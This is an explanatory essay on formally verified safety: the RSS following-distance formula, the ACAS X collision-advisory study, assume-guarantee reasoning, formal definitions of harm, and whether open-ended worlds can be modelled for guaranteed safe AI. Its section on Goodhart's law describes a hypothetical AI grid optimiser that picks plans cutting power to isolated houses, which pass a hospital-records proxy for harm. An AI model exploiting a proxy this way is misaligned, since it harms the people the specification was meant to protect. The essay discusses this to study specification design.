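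The rear car, at speed v_r, does the worst thing it can during its reaction time and accelerates at the full rate a. It covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa. Then it brakes at b_min, which takes another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min). The gap at the start has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, any gap is enough. Comparing where the cars stop is sufficient under the RSS assumption that b_min is smaller than b_max, because once the front car is slower, it stays slower until both have stopped. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink it keeps shrinking, so it is smallest either at the start or when both cars are at rest.

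Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The rear car reacts in 1 second and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in that time, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The front car can then stop in 56.25 metres. The rear car can cover 31.5 metres while it reacts and reach 33 m/s. If it is then sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs at most another 136.1 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 31.5 + 136.1 − 56.25, or about 111 metres. If it is sure to brake at 6 m/s² or more, its braking distance drops to at most 90.75 metres and the safe distance to 66 metres.

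This formula covers a single emergency stop. For a whole journey, RSS adds a rule for when the gap becomes unsafe. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it remains stopped until the gap is safe. The proof that it never hits the car in front works step by step, like the tank's. While the gap is at least d, there is no collision. When the gap first falls below d, the rear car starts to respond, and the definition of d ensures that it can stop in time. Every dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe gap.

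Heavier traffic doesn't make the formula longer. The car works out how hard it may accelerate for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because each rule only restricts acceleration. If the rules also required a car to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and the proof would have to cover all the cars together.

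### What the four numbers cost

Anyone who knows school physics can check the formula, but the numbers that go into it are much easier to dispute. The table keeps the speed, reaction time and acceleration from the example and varies the two braking limits. The last column shows how many cars per hour one lane can carry if each is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Front car brakes at up to | Rear car brakes at no less than | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
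|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 66 m | 1,520 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 123 m | 850 |
| no limit | 4 m/s² | 168 m | 630 |

Further down the table, the model allows the cars to do more, so it is less likely to be wrong about real ones, but less of the rear car's behaviour can be proved safe. In the last row, the rear car has to treat the car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule.

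If the model excludes behaviour that can happen, the proof stays valid but the cars can crash. Suppose the rear car keeps 111 metres back because its model limits the front car's braking to 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The front car then stops after 45 metres instead of 56. If the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at roughly 34 km/h, about 11 metres before it would have stopped.

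The rear car can't measure how well the front car's brakes work, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, perhaps with different ones for wet or icy roads and for computer-driven cars, which usually react faster than people. To approve this one line, a regulator would need data on brakes and tyres, and would have to decide how much traffic flow to give up for a given reduction in risk.

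### What the formula leaves out

Avoiding the car in front is one of the five rules in RSS. Under the other four, a car must not cut in recklessly, must give way even when it has priority if the other driver doesn't, must take care where it can't see far, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. These rules need more definitions. The safe distance between two cars heading towards each other in one lane needs an extra braking limit, because the car on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. Curved roads need a coordinate system that straightens each lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal models and separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions. It joins the two cases by assuming that a car has to stop completely and change gear to switch between them.

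The formula's most important omission is perception. It takes the gap and both speeds as given, so it does not protect a car whose cameras fail to detect a stationary lorry. It also assumes that the car's hardware and software work correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving. They say confirming this would take about 30 billion miles of road tests, which would have to start again after any change to the planning software. For sensing, they claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving is enough, as long as at least two independent systems can detect every object. Less data can be enough because, if each of two independent systems misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But fog or low sun can affect two systems at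 once, so a reviewer would need evidence that they fail independently.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) tested ACAS X against a formal model. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing, warns pilots of large aircraft about possible mid-air collisions. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, and never to turn. It chooses its advice from tables of scores computed by optimisation. There are more than 29 million regions between the table's entries, too many for a direct proof about the whole system. The researchers instead worked out when each piece of advice is safe, independently of the tables, and then compared the results with the advice ACAS X gives.

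In the model, a near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Both aircraft keep a straight course and a constant horizontal speed. One pilot receives advice, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, climbs or descends at a constant rate. If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, for example, the pilot must accelerate upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until she reaches that rate, but she may accelerate harder or climb faster.

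She can therefore follow infinitely many paths, but an intruder flying below her only has to stay clear of the lowest one. On that path she accelerates at exactly the minimum and then climbs at exactly 1,500 feet a minute. If the intruder never enters the danger zone around this path, it never enters the zone around any higher one.

The researchers also proved that any encounter on straight courses can be treated as a head-on encounter in a vertical plane, with a narrower danger zone if the courses don't quite meet. This abstraction is sound, loses nothing, and removes several variables from the model.

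Their first model takes eight lines. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the safety theorem in one line and notes that all of these models depend on the definition of the region in which advice is safe. That region has six geometric cases when written in a form that a computer can check quickly. As with seL4 and CompCert, a reviewer has to spend most of the time on the definitions.

#### A condition the designers found too strict

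At first, advice counted as safe in the model only if a pilot could follow it forever without a near collision. The ACAS X designers told the researchers that this was too restrictive. ACAS X is designed to disturb pilots no more than necessary, so it often begins with a mild instruction such as "do not climb" and gives a stronger one later if the danger remains. The researchers added a looser condition, under which advice is acceptable if later advice can still keep the aircraft apart.

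The looser condition for ACAS X was more useful, but it gave people much longer definitions to review. A delay in the pilot's response had already added three geometric cases to the original six, and limits on how fast the aircraft may climb in response to the first instruction added at least five more. By contrast, two approximations make the following distance useful or useless depending on the number chosen.

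#### What the comparison found

The researchers checked the tables at 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the condition but other available advice would have met it. Under the strict condition, they found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion combinations with no earlier warning in force. Under the looser condition, they found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

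In one case the intruder was 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet a second. It was descending at 1,500 feet a minute while the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 1,980. Without advice, the two would have passed about 560 feet apart vertically. But the table advised "do not climb". If the pilot had levelled off and received no further instruction, the intruder would have come down to her height just as the aircraft met.

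In another case both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and coming down faster. The table's advice was to keep descending. By the time a second instruction could take effect, even the strongest available descent or climb would have been too late to prevent a near collision. An immediate instruction to climb, or to stop descending, would have left time to avoid it.

These findings don't mean that ACAS X was dangerous in billions of situations. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some counterexamples are harmless. The researchers also ran many of the strict counterexamples through the full system, and later advice resolved the danger in many of them. The ACAS X team had also found the "do not climb" flaw through simulation and was already correcting it. The comparison's advantage was that it covered every entry in the tables and produced difficult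 cases for further tests.

The results also depend heavily on the model's limits. With the longest delays, the researchers found 32 million counterexamples to the looser condition when they allowed the pilot almost no acceleration before she responded, and 899 million when they allowed up to half the acceleration of gravity. This more cautious model also raised the number of combinations in which no available advice met the condition, and so none could be proved safe, from 11.6 billion to 14.2 billion.

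Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because ACAS X also has to choose advice for situations between the points they checked. They assumed that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, but real sensors are imprecise. Their model also leaves out air traffic controllers. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the predecessor of ACAS X and a controller gave conflicting instructions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) revisits the assumption that the intruder flies straight, and treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can make decisions too.

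### Proving the parts separately

A large system needs a large model even if the model of each part is short. Engineers can avoid reviewing everything at once by proving a guarantee for each part under stated assumptions about its surroundings. They then check that the other parts' guarantees justify those assumptions. Amir Pnueli introduced this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in 1985.

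Suppose the water tank supplies a shower through a valve that mixes three parts of hot water with five parts of cold mains water. The tank's water is guaranteed to be at most 80 degrees, assuming that nothing except its own heater warms it. The valve's mixture is guaranteed to be at most 42.5 degrees, assuming that the hot water is at most 80 and the cold water at most 20. The tank's guarantee justifies the valve's assumption about hot water. That leaves the owner to check that nothing else heats the tank and that the mains water is never warmer than 20 degrees.

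The final guarantee leaves out the 80-degree limit between the tank and the valve, much as CompCert's left out its intermediate languages. If the owner buys a new tank, only the tank's proof has to change, provided the new tank guarantees the same limit. The method can also waste some safety margin, because the valve has to be safe at 80 degrees even though the original tank's water provably never passes 75.

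Capucci and Myers give a general form of this argument. Let φ mark a part's safe states, α the inputs it assumes and γ the outputs it guarantees. If the part is in state s and receives input i, it moves to state u(s, i), and its output in state s is v(s). The certificate consists of two claims:

- φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i)).
- φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

An engineer has to show that a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state, and that a safe state produces an acceptable output. To connect several parts, the engineer also has to show that their guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, justify each part's assumptions. The parts' guarantees must also imply the whole system's guarantee.

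The rule allows two parts to depend on each other without making the argument circular. Each part's output depends only on its current state, so if both parts are safe now, both outputs are acceptable now, and both parts are still safe at the next step.

Capucci and Myers extend the method from safety to stability. Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its resting point. For a system with outside disturbances, they can use the function to show that small disturbances push the system only a small distance away. When two such systems are connected, the output of one disturbs the other and uses up part of the available margin. Capucci and Myers add up these amounts, and the connected system passes the stability check only if enough margin is left. Parts that are each stable can fail this check once they are connected.

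Nobody has yet shown that this general theory works at scale. The ARIA-funded paper develops the algebra with small textbook examples and leaves practical implementations to future work. Two other papers extend the approach to barrier certificates, the kind that showed that the tank stays below 75 degrees. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) combines certificates from different layers of a control system, as long as the layers communicate through an explicit interface that records how each constrains the other. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) does the same for controllers that run one after another.

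The basic method has been in practical use for longer. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes KeYmaera, which verifies a large system by splitting it up and proving properties of the parts. KeYmaera was the forerunner of the main prover behind the ACAS X theorems. According to *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), the avionics company Rockwell Collins had also developed techniques of this kind for models of system architecture. In aircraft and control systems, engineers choose where one part ends and the next begins, and they can write down what passes between the parts.

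## Defining harm in a formula

The models of cars and aircraft discussed so far are meant to protect people but do not represent them. Engineers chose a minimum distance between vehicles, such as 500 feet, and checked whether the vehicles could come closer. For an AI system that works in many settings, no single distance would keep people safe, so its specification would have to refer to harm directly.

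Dalrymple gives an example of such a specification in his 2024 thesis. Suppose someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would not have come to harm if the controller had done nothing. The probability of this must stay below 1 in 10,000:

E_{ω∼Ω} [ ∃v∈V: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

- ω is one complete set of circumstances that the controller doesn't influence, such as the weather and equipment faults. Ω gives the probabilities of these circumstances.
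- S is the controller's place in the world model. "S ↦ AIController" puts the AI system there, and "S ↦ DoNothing" puts an inactive controller there.
- WorldModel(…)(ω) is the whole course of events that follows.
- v is a person, V is the set of people who matter, and Harmed(v)(…) is true if v comes to harm in that course of events.
- ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
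- E takes an average over all circumstances, with 1 for those in which the statement in brackets is true and 0 for the others. The result is a probability.

Both halves use the same ω, so the weather and the faults stay fixed and only the controller changes. The second half is needed because people often come to harm for reasons unrelated to the controller. Without it, the formula would count every heart attack in a city as harm caused by the controller of the city's electricity grid. Ammann keeps the comparison with doing nothing in the 2026 revision of the thesis.

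### What the comparison requires

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example that shows what the second half does. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. The table divides patients by what happens to them with and without treatment.

| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
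|---|---|---|---|
| survives | survives | 50% | 40% |
| survives | dies | 0% | 10% |
| dies | survives | 30% | 40% |
| dies | dies | 20% | 10% |

With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. Treatment 1 kills nobody, but with treatment 2, one patient in ten dies who would have lived without it. Dalrymple's formula counts only these deaths, so for a single patient, treatment 1 meets the limit and treatment 2 exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

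No clinical trial can measure the second row, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial would show only that 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive, which is compatible with any value from 0 to 20 per cent in the second row. To narrow the range, the world model has to describe how the treatment works, and the reviewer has to judge that description using evidence other than survival rates.

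The formula takes one line, but it depends on the definition of "Harmed" and on the entire world model. Dalrymple suggests writing the definition in the same language as the model. If the definition reads "v dies or spends a night in hospital because of an injury", a model with only the positions and speeds of two aircraft is not enough. The model must also describe what a collision does to a cabin, what that does to the people inside, and when doctors admit a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about the borderline cases.

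The word "someone" also makes the limit apply to everyone's combined risk. Suppose a vaccine causes a severe reaction in one healthy person in a million. Once an AI system has given it to 100 people, the probability that at least one of them reacts reaches 1 in 10,000. A larger vaccination campaign exceeds the limit even if it saves thousands of lives, because the formula leaves out the harm that vaccination prevents.

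A city could have a similar problem with its traffic lights. Suppose an AI controller halves the number of accidents compared with the old timetable. It also changes when every car reaches every junction, so in a large city, at least one person who would have been safe under the old timetable will almost certainly be in an accident within a year, and the controller will fail. It would pass if the city compared the total number of accidents instead, but comparing totals would also remove the difference between treatments 1 and 2.

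### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

Dalrymple lists autopilots among the possible applications. If an autopilot does nothing and nobody else is flying, the aircraft crashes. The second half of the formula then treats everyone on board as harmed, so no injury to them can count against the controller. An autopilot that flew every aircraft into an uninhabited mountainside would therefore meet the limit.

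An obvious repair is to compare the AI system with an existing autopilot. This changes one word of the formula but adds a full description of the autopilot to the specification. A comparison with a human pilot needs a model of the pilot. In the ACAS X study, Jeannin and colleagues kept their pilot model short by allowing a range of reactions, but that doesn't work well here, because a model that allows any reaction also allows a perfect pilot who would have saved everybody. A proof has to cover that possibility, so every injury that a perfect pilot could have prevented counts against the AI system again.

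The formula also doesn't count withheld help as harm. Suppose an AI system in a hospital can order treatment 1 for a patient but doesn't. Its inaction is the same as the "do nothing" comparison, so the formula gives a zero probability of harm. A system that never does anything always passes, like the drone that stays on the ground.

Richens and colleagues deal with this by changing the default, which is the action used for comparison. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, then giving it is the default. Doing nothing then has a 30 per cent probability of harm, because 30 per cent of patients (the third row of the table) die without treatment 1 and would have survived with it. The probability is 0 if the default is "do nothing", which Richens and colleagues keep for a passing stranger with no duty to the patient. The specification therefore has to include the guidelines and rules for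 who has a duty to follow them.

Harm can also occur after the period a formula covers. Dalrymple gives a general form for the properties he wants to prove: if a condition A holds at time t₀, the probability that B holds at time t₁ lies in a given range. Suppose t₁ is one year after t₀, and a factory controller lets solvent seep into the groundwater. If people who drink the water fall ill ten years later, their illness falls outside the period covered by the formula.

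If the owner extends the period to 30 years, the model has to cover where people will drill wells and how the factory will change in that time. It also has to be far more reliable. To keep the model's own chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 over 30 years, its chance of failure per day must be at most about 1 in 110 million. The owner can instead keep the one-year period and count a high level of solvent at the end of the year as harm. That adds only a line or two, but someone has to identify every other slow hazard and add a line for each.

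### Two definitions of harm

Two research groups have proposed general definitions of harm. Both use causal models, which describe a situation as a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. One can find out what would have happened under a different action by changing the action's value and solving the equations again.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is for the person concerned. They also set a default utility, which is roughly what the person was entitled to expect. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

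- H1: the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- H2: for some alternative action, the choice of the actual action over the alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

For "strict harm" they add a third condition, H3, that the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

H2's definition of "caused" goes further than asking what would have happened otherwise, because one may keep some other variables at their actual values while changing the action. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so their deaths don't count in Dalrymple's formula. But the rebels did not actually kill the refugees, and if that fact is kept fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live. Under H2, the bombing therefore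 caused their deaths and harmed them.

In a second example, a self-driving car approaches a stationary car on a motorway. Its designers allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, but it would hit the stationary car in 8 seconds. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, and its owner, Bob, is injured. Beckers and colleagues give this outcome a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the stationary car and 1 for no injury. The default utility is also 1.

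H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds, because Bob is unhurt if one removes the swerve but keeps fixed that the car didn't hit the stationary one. So the car harmed Bob. But without the swerve it would have hit the stationary car, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, H3 holds and the harm is strict. To check the manufacturer's claim, a reviewer would have to notice that the model lacked the alert option.

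Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default utility. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is:

h = Σ P(y* under the default, given what happened) × max(0, U(y* under the default) − U(y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have produced, and U is the person's utility. The "max" excludes cases where the person would have been no better off under the default action. For one person, with "do nothing" as the default and a utility of 0 for harm and 1 for no harm, the expected value of h before the action equals the probability in Dalrymple's formula. His formula is close to a special case of this definition, so it has the same difficulty of choosing a default.

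The groups have published counterexamples to each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so h is zero even though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default in this case should be no treatment.

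In their own counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. Under H2, we can hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong, because nothing the officer could do would have saved the soldier.

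Another pair of their examples casts doubt on whether any formula could settle such cases from the equations alone. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by someone she can't stop. The equations and utilities are identical, but most people would say Alice harmed Bob only in the first case. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues let the user choose which causal paths to include. For the theft they leave out the effect on the other thief, and for the shooting they include the effect on the torturer. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result.

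The formula for h takes one line, and H1 to H3 take perhaps ten, including the definition of a cause. But someone must supply a causal model, a utility and a default before either definition can be applied, and both groups say they have no general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues note that whether a diner harms a waiter by leaving no tip depends on the country. They would like the default to be a function of the context, which in an open domain means a rule for every kind of situation the AI system might meet.

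In a narrow domain the inputs can be short too. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The causal model was one equation fitted to trial data, the utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was no drug. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day. When they gave harm a heavy weight, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. A lower dose could avoid 90 per cent of the expected harm while giving up 2 per cent of the benefit. A doctor could review all of these inputs, though the equation also predicts how individual patients would have fared without the drug, which the trials did not measure.

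### Grades of specification and the neural predicate

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to produce it. The ranking does not account for length or difficulty. The last column of the table adds what people would have to read.

| Level | Specification | What people would read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system | No formal text |
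| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A short text whose effect depends on the AI system |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | All of it, often a few lines plus definitions |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks for some concepts | The logic, but not the networks |
| 5 | Many parts written by AI, each audited by people | Every part |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | All of it, at a length nobody knows |
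| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | All of it, if anyone could write it |

The rules for the water tank and for the safe following distance are at level 3. Dalrymple's formula could be at level 4, 5 or 6, depending on who or what defines "Harmed".

At level 4, the definition is a neural predicate, a term whose meaning comes from a trained network. Developers could show people many descriptions of events, ask whether anyone in them came to harm, and train a network to give the same answers. "Harmed(v)" would then mean that the network's output for person v is above, say, 0.5. A verifier can work with this because a network is mathematically a function. The reviewer can still read the rest of the formula, including the limit of 1 in 10,000 and the comparison with doing nothing. At level 2, even the interpretation of those parts would depend on a black box.

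The formula is still one line long, but the full specification includes the network. A network with a million weights, printed one to a line at the density of the seL4 proof, would fill about 17,500 pages. A reviewer could not learn from reading them which outcomes the network classifies as harmful. The reviewer can only test the network on a finite set of examples, and proof was supposed to give more assurance than such tests. The proof shows that the network will rarely classify an outcome as harmful, but the evidence that people will rarely be harmed still depends on the tests.

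More training data may not solve this. In reward learning, a system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues report that even unlimited data from most sources would fit several different reward functions, and that the results depend heavily on assumptions about how people produce the data. They also say that people usually can't interpret the learned function, which they call a serious issue.

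### Why a rough proxy fails under strong optimisation

A proxy is something that usually correlates with what one cares about and is easier to measure. Hospital admissions are a proxy for harm, and so is the output of a neural predicate. Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to constrain a system that plans well.

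Suppose a grid operator defines harm as an injury that appears in hospital records, and an AI system looks for the cheapest way to run the grid through the winter without causing such harm. One plan in 1,000 cuts off isolated houses on freezing nights. These plans are always the cheapest, because isolated houses cost the most to supply. Some people in those houses die at home without reaching a hospital, so their deaths do not count as harm and the plans pass.

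The proxy is wrong about one plan in 1,000, so an operator who tested it on randomly chosen plans would find it 99.9 per cent accurate. But the cheapest plans are the ones it gets wrong, so the system is more likely to pick a deadly plan when it searches more of them. If it considers 10 plans that pass, the chance is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 plans it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is more than 99.99 per cent.

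A proof doesn't remove this problem, since a verifier would correctly certify that the chosen plan causes no recorded injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that can be completely satisfied. This helps somewhat, because once the system meets the limit on recorded injuries, it gains nothing by reducing them further, for instance by closing hospitals. But it still benefits from saving money, and a search for savings was enough to find the deadly plans.

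### Avoiding a definition of harm

One reply is to choose a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If the water in a shower never exceeds 42.5°C, it is unlikely to scald anyone, and the reviewer doesn't need an exact definition of a scald. The rule is also hard for an optimiser to exploit, because it limits a physical quantity closely tied to the injury. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that specific conditions like this can replace a general definition of harm for many specialised systems. For AI systems that design drugs, for example, they suggest limiting how dangerous the molecules may be.

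Each such condition covers only the kind of harm its author had in mind. A controller can prevent scalding in the shower by keeping the tank lukewarm, but *Legionella* bacteria grow in lukewarm water. A condition broad enough to cover most kinds of harm tends to prevent useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requirements that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn about it. A system that met them could hardly balance an electricity grid. Rules that restrict a system's actions directly, such as a ban on certain commands, need no definition of harm either, but the permitted actions can still cause harm.

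Another reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues take from Seshia and colleagues, is to specify the whole system where its parts are too hard to specify. Nobody can write down exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian, so nobody can fully specify the network that detects pedestrians. But an engineer needs only the positions of the car and the people around it to state the requirement that the car does not hit anyone.

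To prove that the car hits nobody, the engineer still has to assume how often and for how long the detection network can miss a person. This keeps the safety specification short by moving the difficult part into the world model, where a reviewer can at least compare it with data. It works for cars because a collision is a physical event that people can recognise and measure, whereas the harm done by a chatbot's bad advice usually isn't.

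## Whether an open-ended world fits in a model people can read

Moving the difficult part of a safety requirement into the world model only helps if people can still review the world model. For a car, that may mean a few limits on braking and on how often the cameras miss a pedestrian. An AI system that advises patients or trades on markets works in an open domain, where nobody can list the relevant objects, causes and failures in advance. The case against guaranteed safe AI in such domains has five premises:

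1. Safety depends on outcomes, so a proof of safety needs a world model.
2. The world model has to cover every path by which the AI system could cause a forbidden outcome.
3. In an open domain, many of these paths run through people, markets and living things.
4. No short text describes people, markets and living things accurately enough for a proof.
5. People can't reliably audit a long text.

If all five premises are true, nobody can approve a full specification for an open domain the way a reviewer can approve the six lines about the water tank. But each is open to a serious objection.

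The objection to the first premise is that some useful guarantees hardly depend on outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. Both need only short specifications and would make many attacks harder. However, a chip with a working time limit can still run a program that gives dangerous medical advice. The first premise therefore still holds for proofs that people won't come to harm.

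### Listing every path to harm

Researchers encountered the second premise in the early decades of AI, when they tried to describe the world to computers in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem: specifying what an action changes doesn't specify what it leaves unchanged. For example, "Switching on the heater warms the water" doesn't rule out that switching it on also drains the tank. A full description of 100 actions and 1,000 properties could need nearly 100,000 statements that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

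Logicians later found a shorter way to write this. For each property, they list everything that can change it and state that nothing else can. This takes about 1,000 statements, but each is true only if its list is complete.

McCarthy also described the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work. Turning the key starts a car, for example, unless the battery is flat, the fuel has run out or somebody has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe.

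A nondeterministic limit can replace many such conditions. Suppose the tank's model allowed the water to gain up to 1 degree a minute with the heater off, whatever the cause. The reviewer would then not have to consider sunlight, a hot room or a small fire. But the model would also allow the water to pass 80 degrees with the heater off, so the tank could not be proved safe. To restore the proof, the owner would need either a cooling system or a list of the causes that the model excludes.

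Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the largest attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand. In 1986 he estimated that it would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and facts, roughly 100 times his estimate, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Printed one to a line at the density of the seL4 proof, these rules and facts would fill more than 400,000 pages. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold Cyc for specialised uses, but Cyc never contained enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

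Cyc is evidence about how long a description of common sense gets, but it doesn't directly test the second premise, because Lenat wanted it to cover what any adult knows and a world model has to cover only what is relevant to its specification. The model for the safe following distance, for example, leaves out nearly everything a driver knows about cars.

Even a specialised program can have an enormous number of relevant paths if it is connected to the internet. Suppose a hospital's database has an undiscovered bug that makes it delete patient records after a certain sequence of ordinary requests. To prove that a program elsewhere never sends that sequence, the model would have to describe the software on every computer the program can reach, including its bugs. The HACMS researchers had an easier task because they proved that messages from outside couldn't take over their quadcopter, and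 didn't need to prove that the quadcopter's messages would never damage somebody else's machine.

Engineers can also change the world to make it easier to describe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed building critical infrastructure from provably safe parts. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the proposal, the lowest layer would consist of simple sensors, memory and processors. Each would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, and with a way to reveal failure or tampering. Proofs for larger systems would build on the proofs of their parts.

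This is the best objection to the second premise, because blocking paths removes the need to list them. If the hospital replaced its database with one that provably preserves its records whatever requests arrive, nobody would have to model the programs that send the requests. The approach suits locks, chips and servers, which people make and can replace, but not patients, who may still act on bad advice that reaches them over a perfectly secure network.

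### Biology and human behaviour

Many applications of guaranteed safe AI involve little of the open world, which is a reason to doubt the third premise. Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples. One is an AI system that translates programs from one language to another. Its world model consists of limits on the programs' inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Another is a medical adviser, whose world model covers the human body and the environmental causes of disease. The third premise has little bearing on the translator, but it clearly applies to the adviser.

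In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used tool for testing software, discusses Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

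In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. Simulating how a virus makes somebody ill would be far harder, because the illness can take days to develop and a human body has trillions of much more complicated cells. The simulation would also need data on the state of the body at the start, and there would be a lot of it. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which researchers at Google and Harvard published in 2024, takes up 1.4 million gigabytes.

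However, a safety proof may not need a simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. An engineer could list dangerous sequences and write a rule that the machine rejects any order containing one of them. The rule takes a few lines, and biologists can check the list, but the rule would not stop somebody from ordering a new pathogen that isn't on it. The same paper's more ambitious example, a bound on the risk of any sequence, does need a model that relates molecular structure to disease. The dispute is therefore partly about which guarantee people have in mind.

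The framework's supporters concede much of the fourth premise when it comes to human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They add that people may be unable to write sufficiently accurate models of the economy or of sensitive ecosystems entirely by hand.

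One proposal is to model people nondeterministically, so that a proof covers everything a person might do. This keeps the model short, and it worked in the ACAS X study because the researchers could assume a limit on how hard the pilot would accelerate. There is no obvious limit of this kind for someone who asks a chatbot how to store bleach. If the model allows any reaction to any answer, the person may misread correct advice and mix the bleach with acid, so no useful chatbot could be proved safe. If the model excludes that reaction, somebody has to justify excluding it.

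A better objection to the fourth premise is that a complicated task doesn't always need a complicated world model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess with a program that plays chess well. The rules fill a page or two, while the program may have millions of weights. They expect the world model to be simpler than the AI system in many domains, but call this an empirical question. Chess is a favourable case because people invented its rules, and the pieces can't do anything the rules don't describe. A hospital also has written rules, but its patients can get worse in ways those rules don't mention.

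### Attempts to prove that it can't be done

Several recent papers try to prove parts of this argument mathematically. Such a proof would rule out a solution even from a much more capable AI system.

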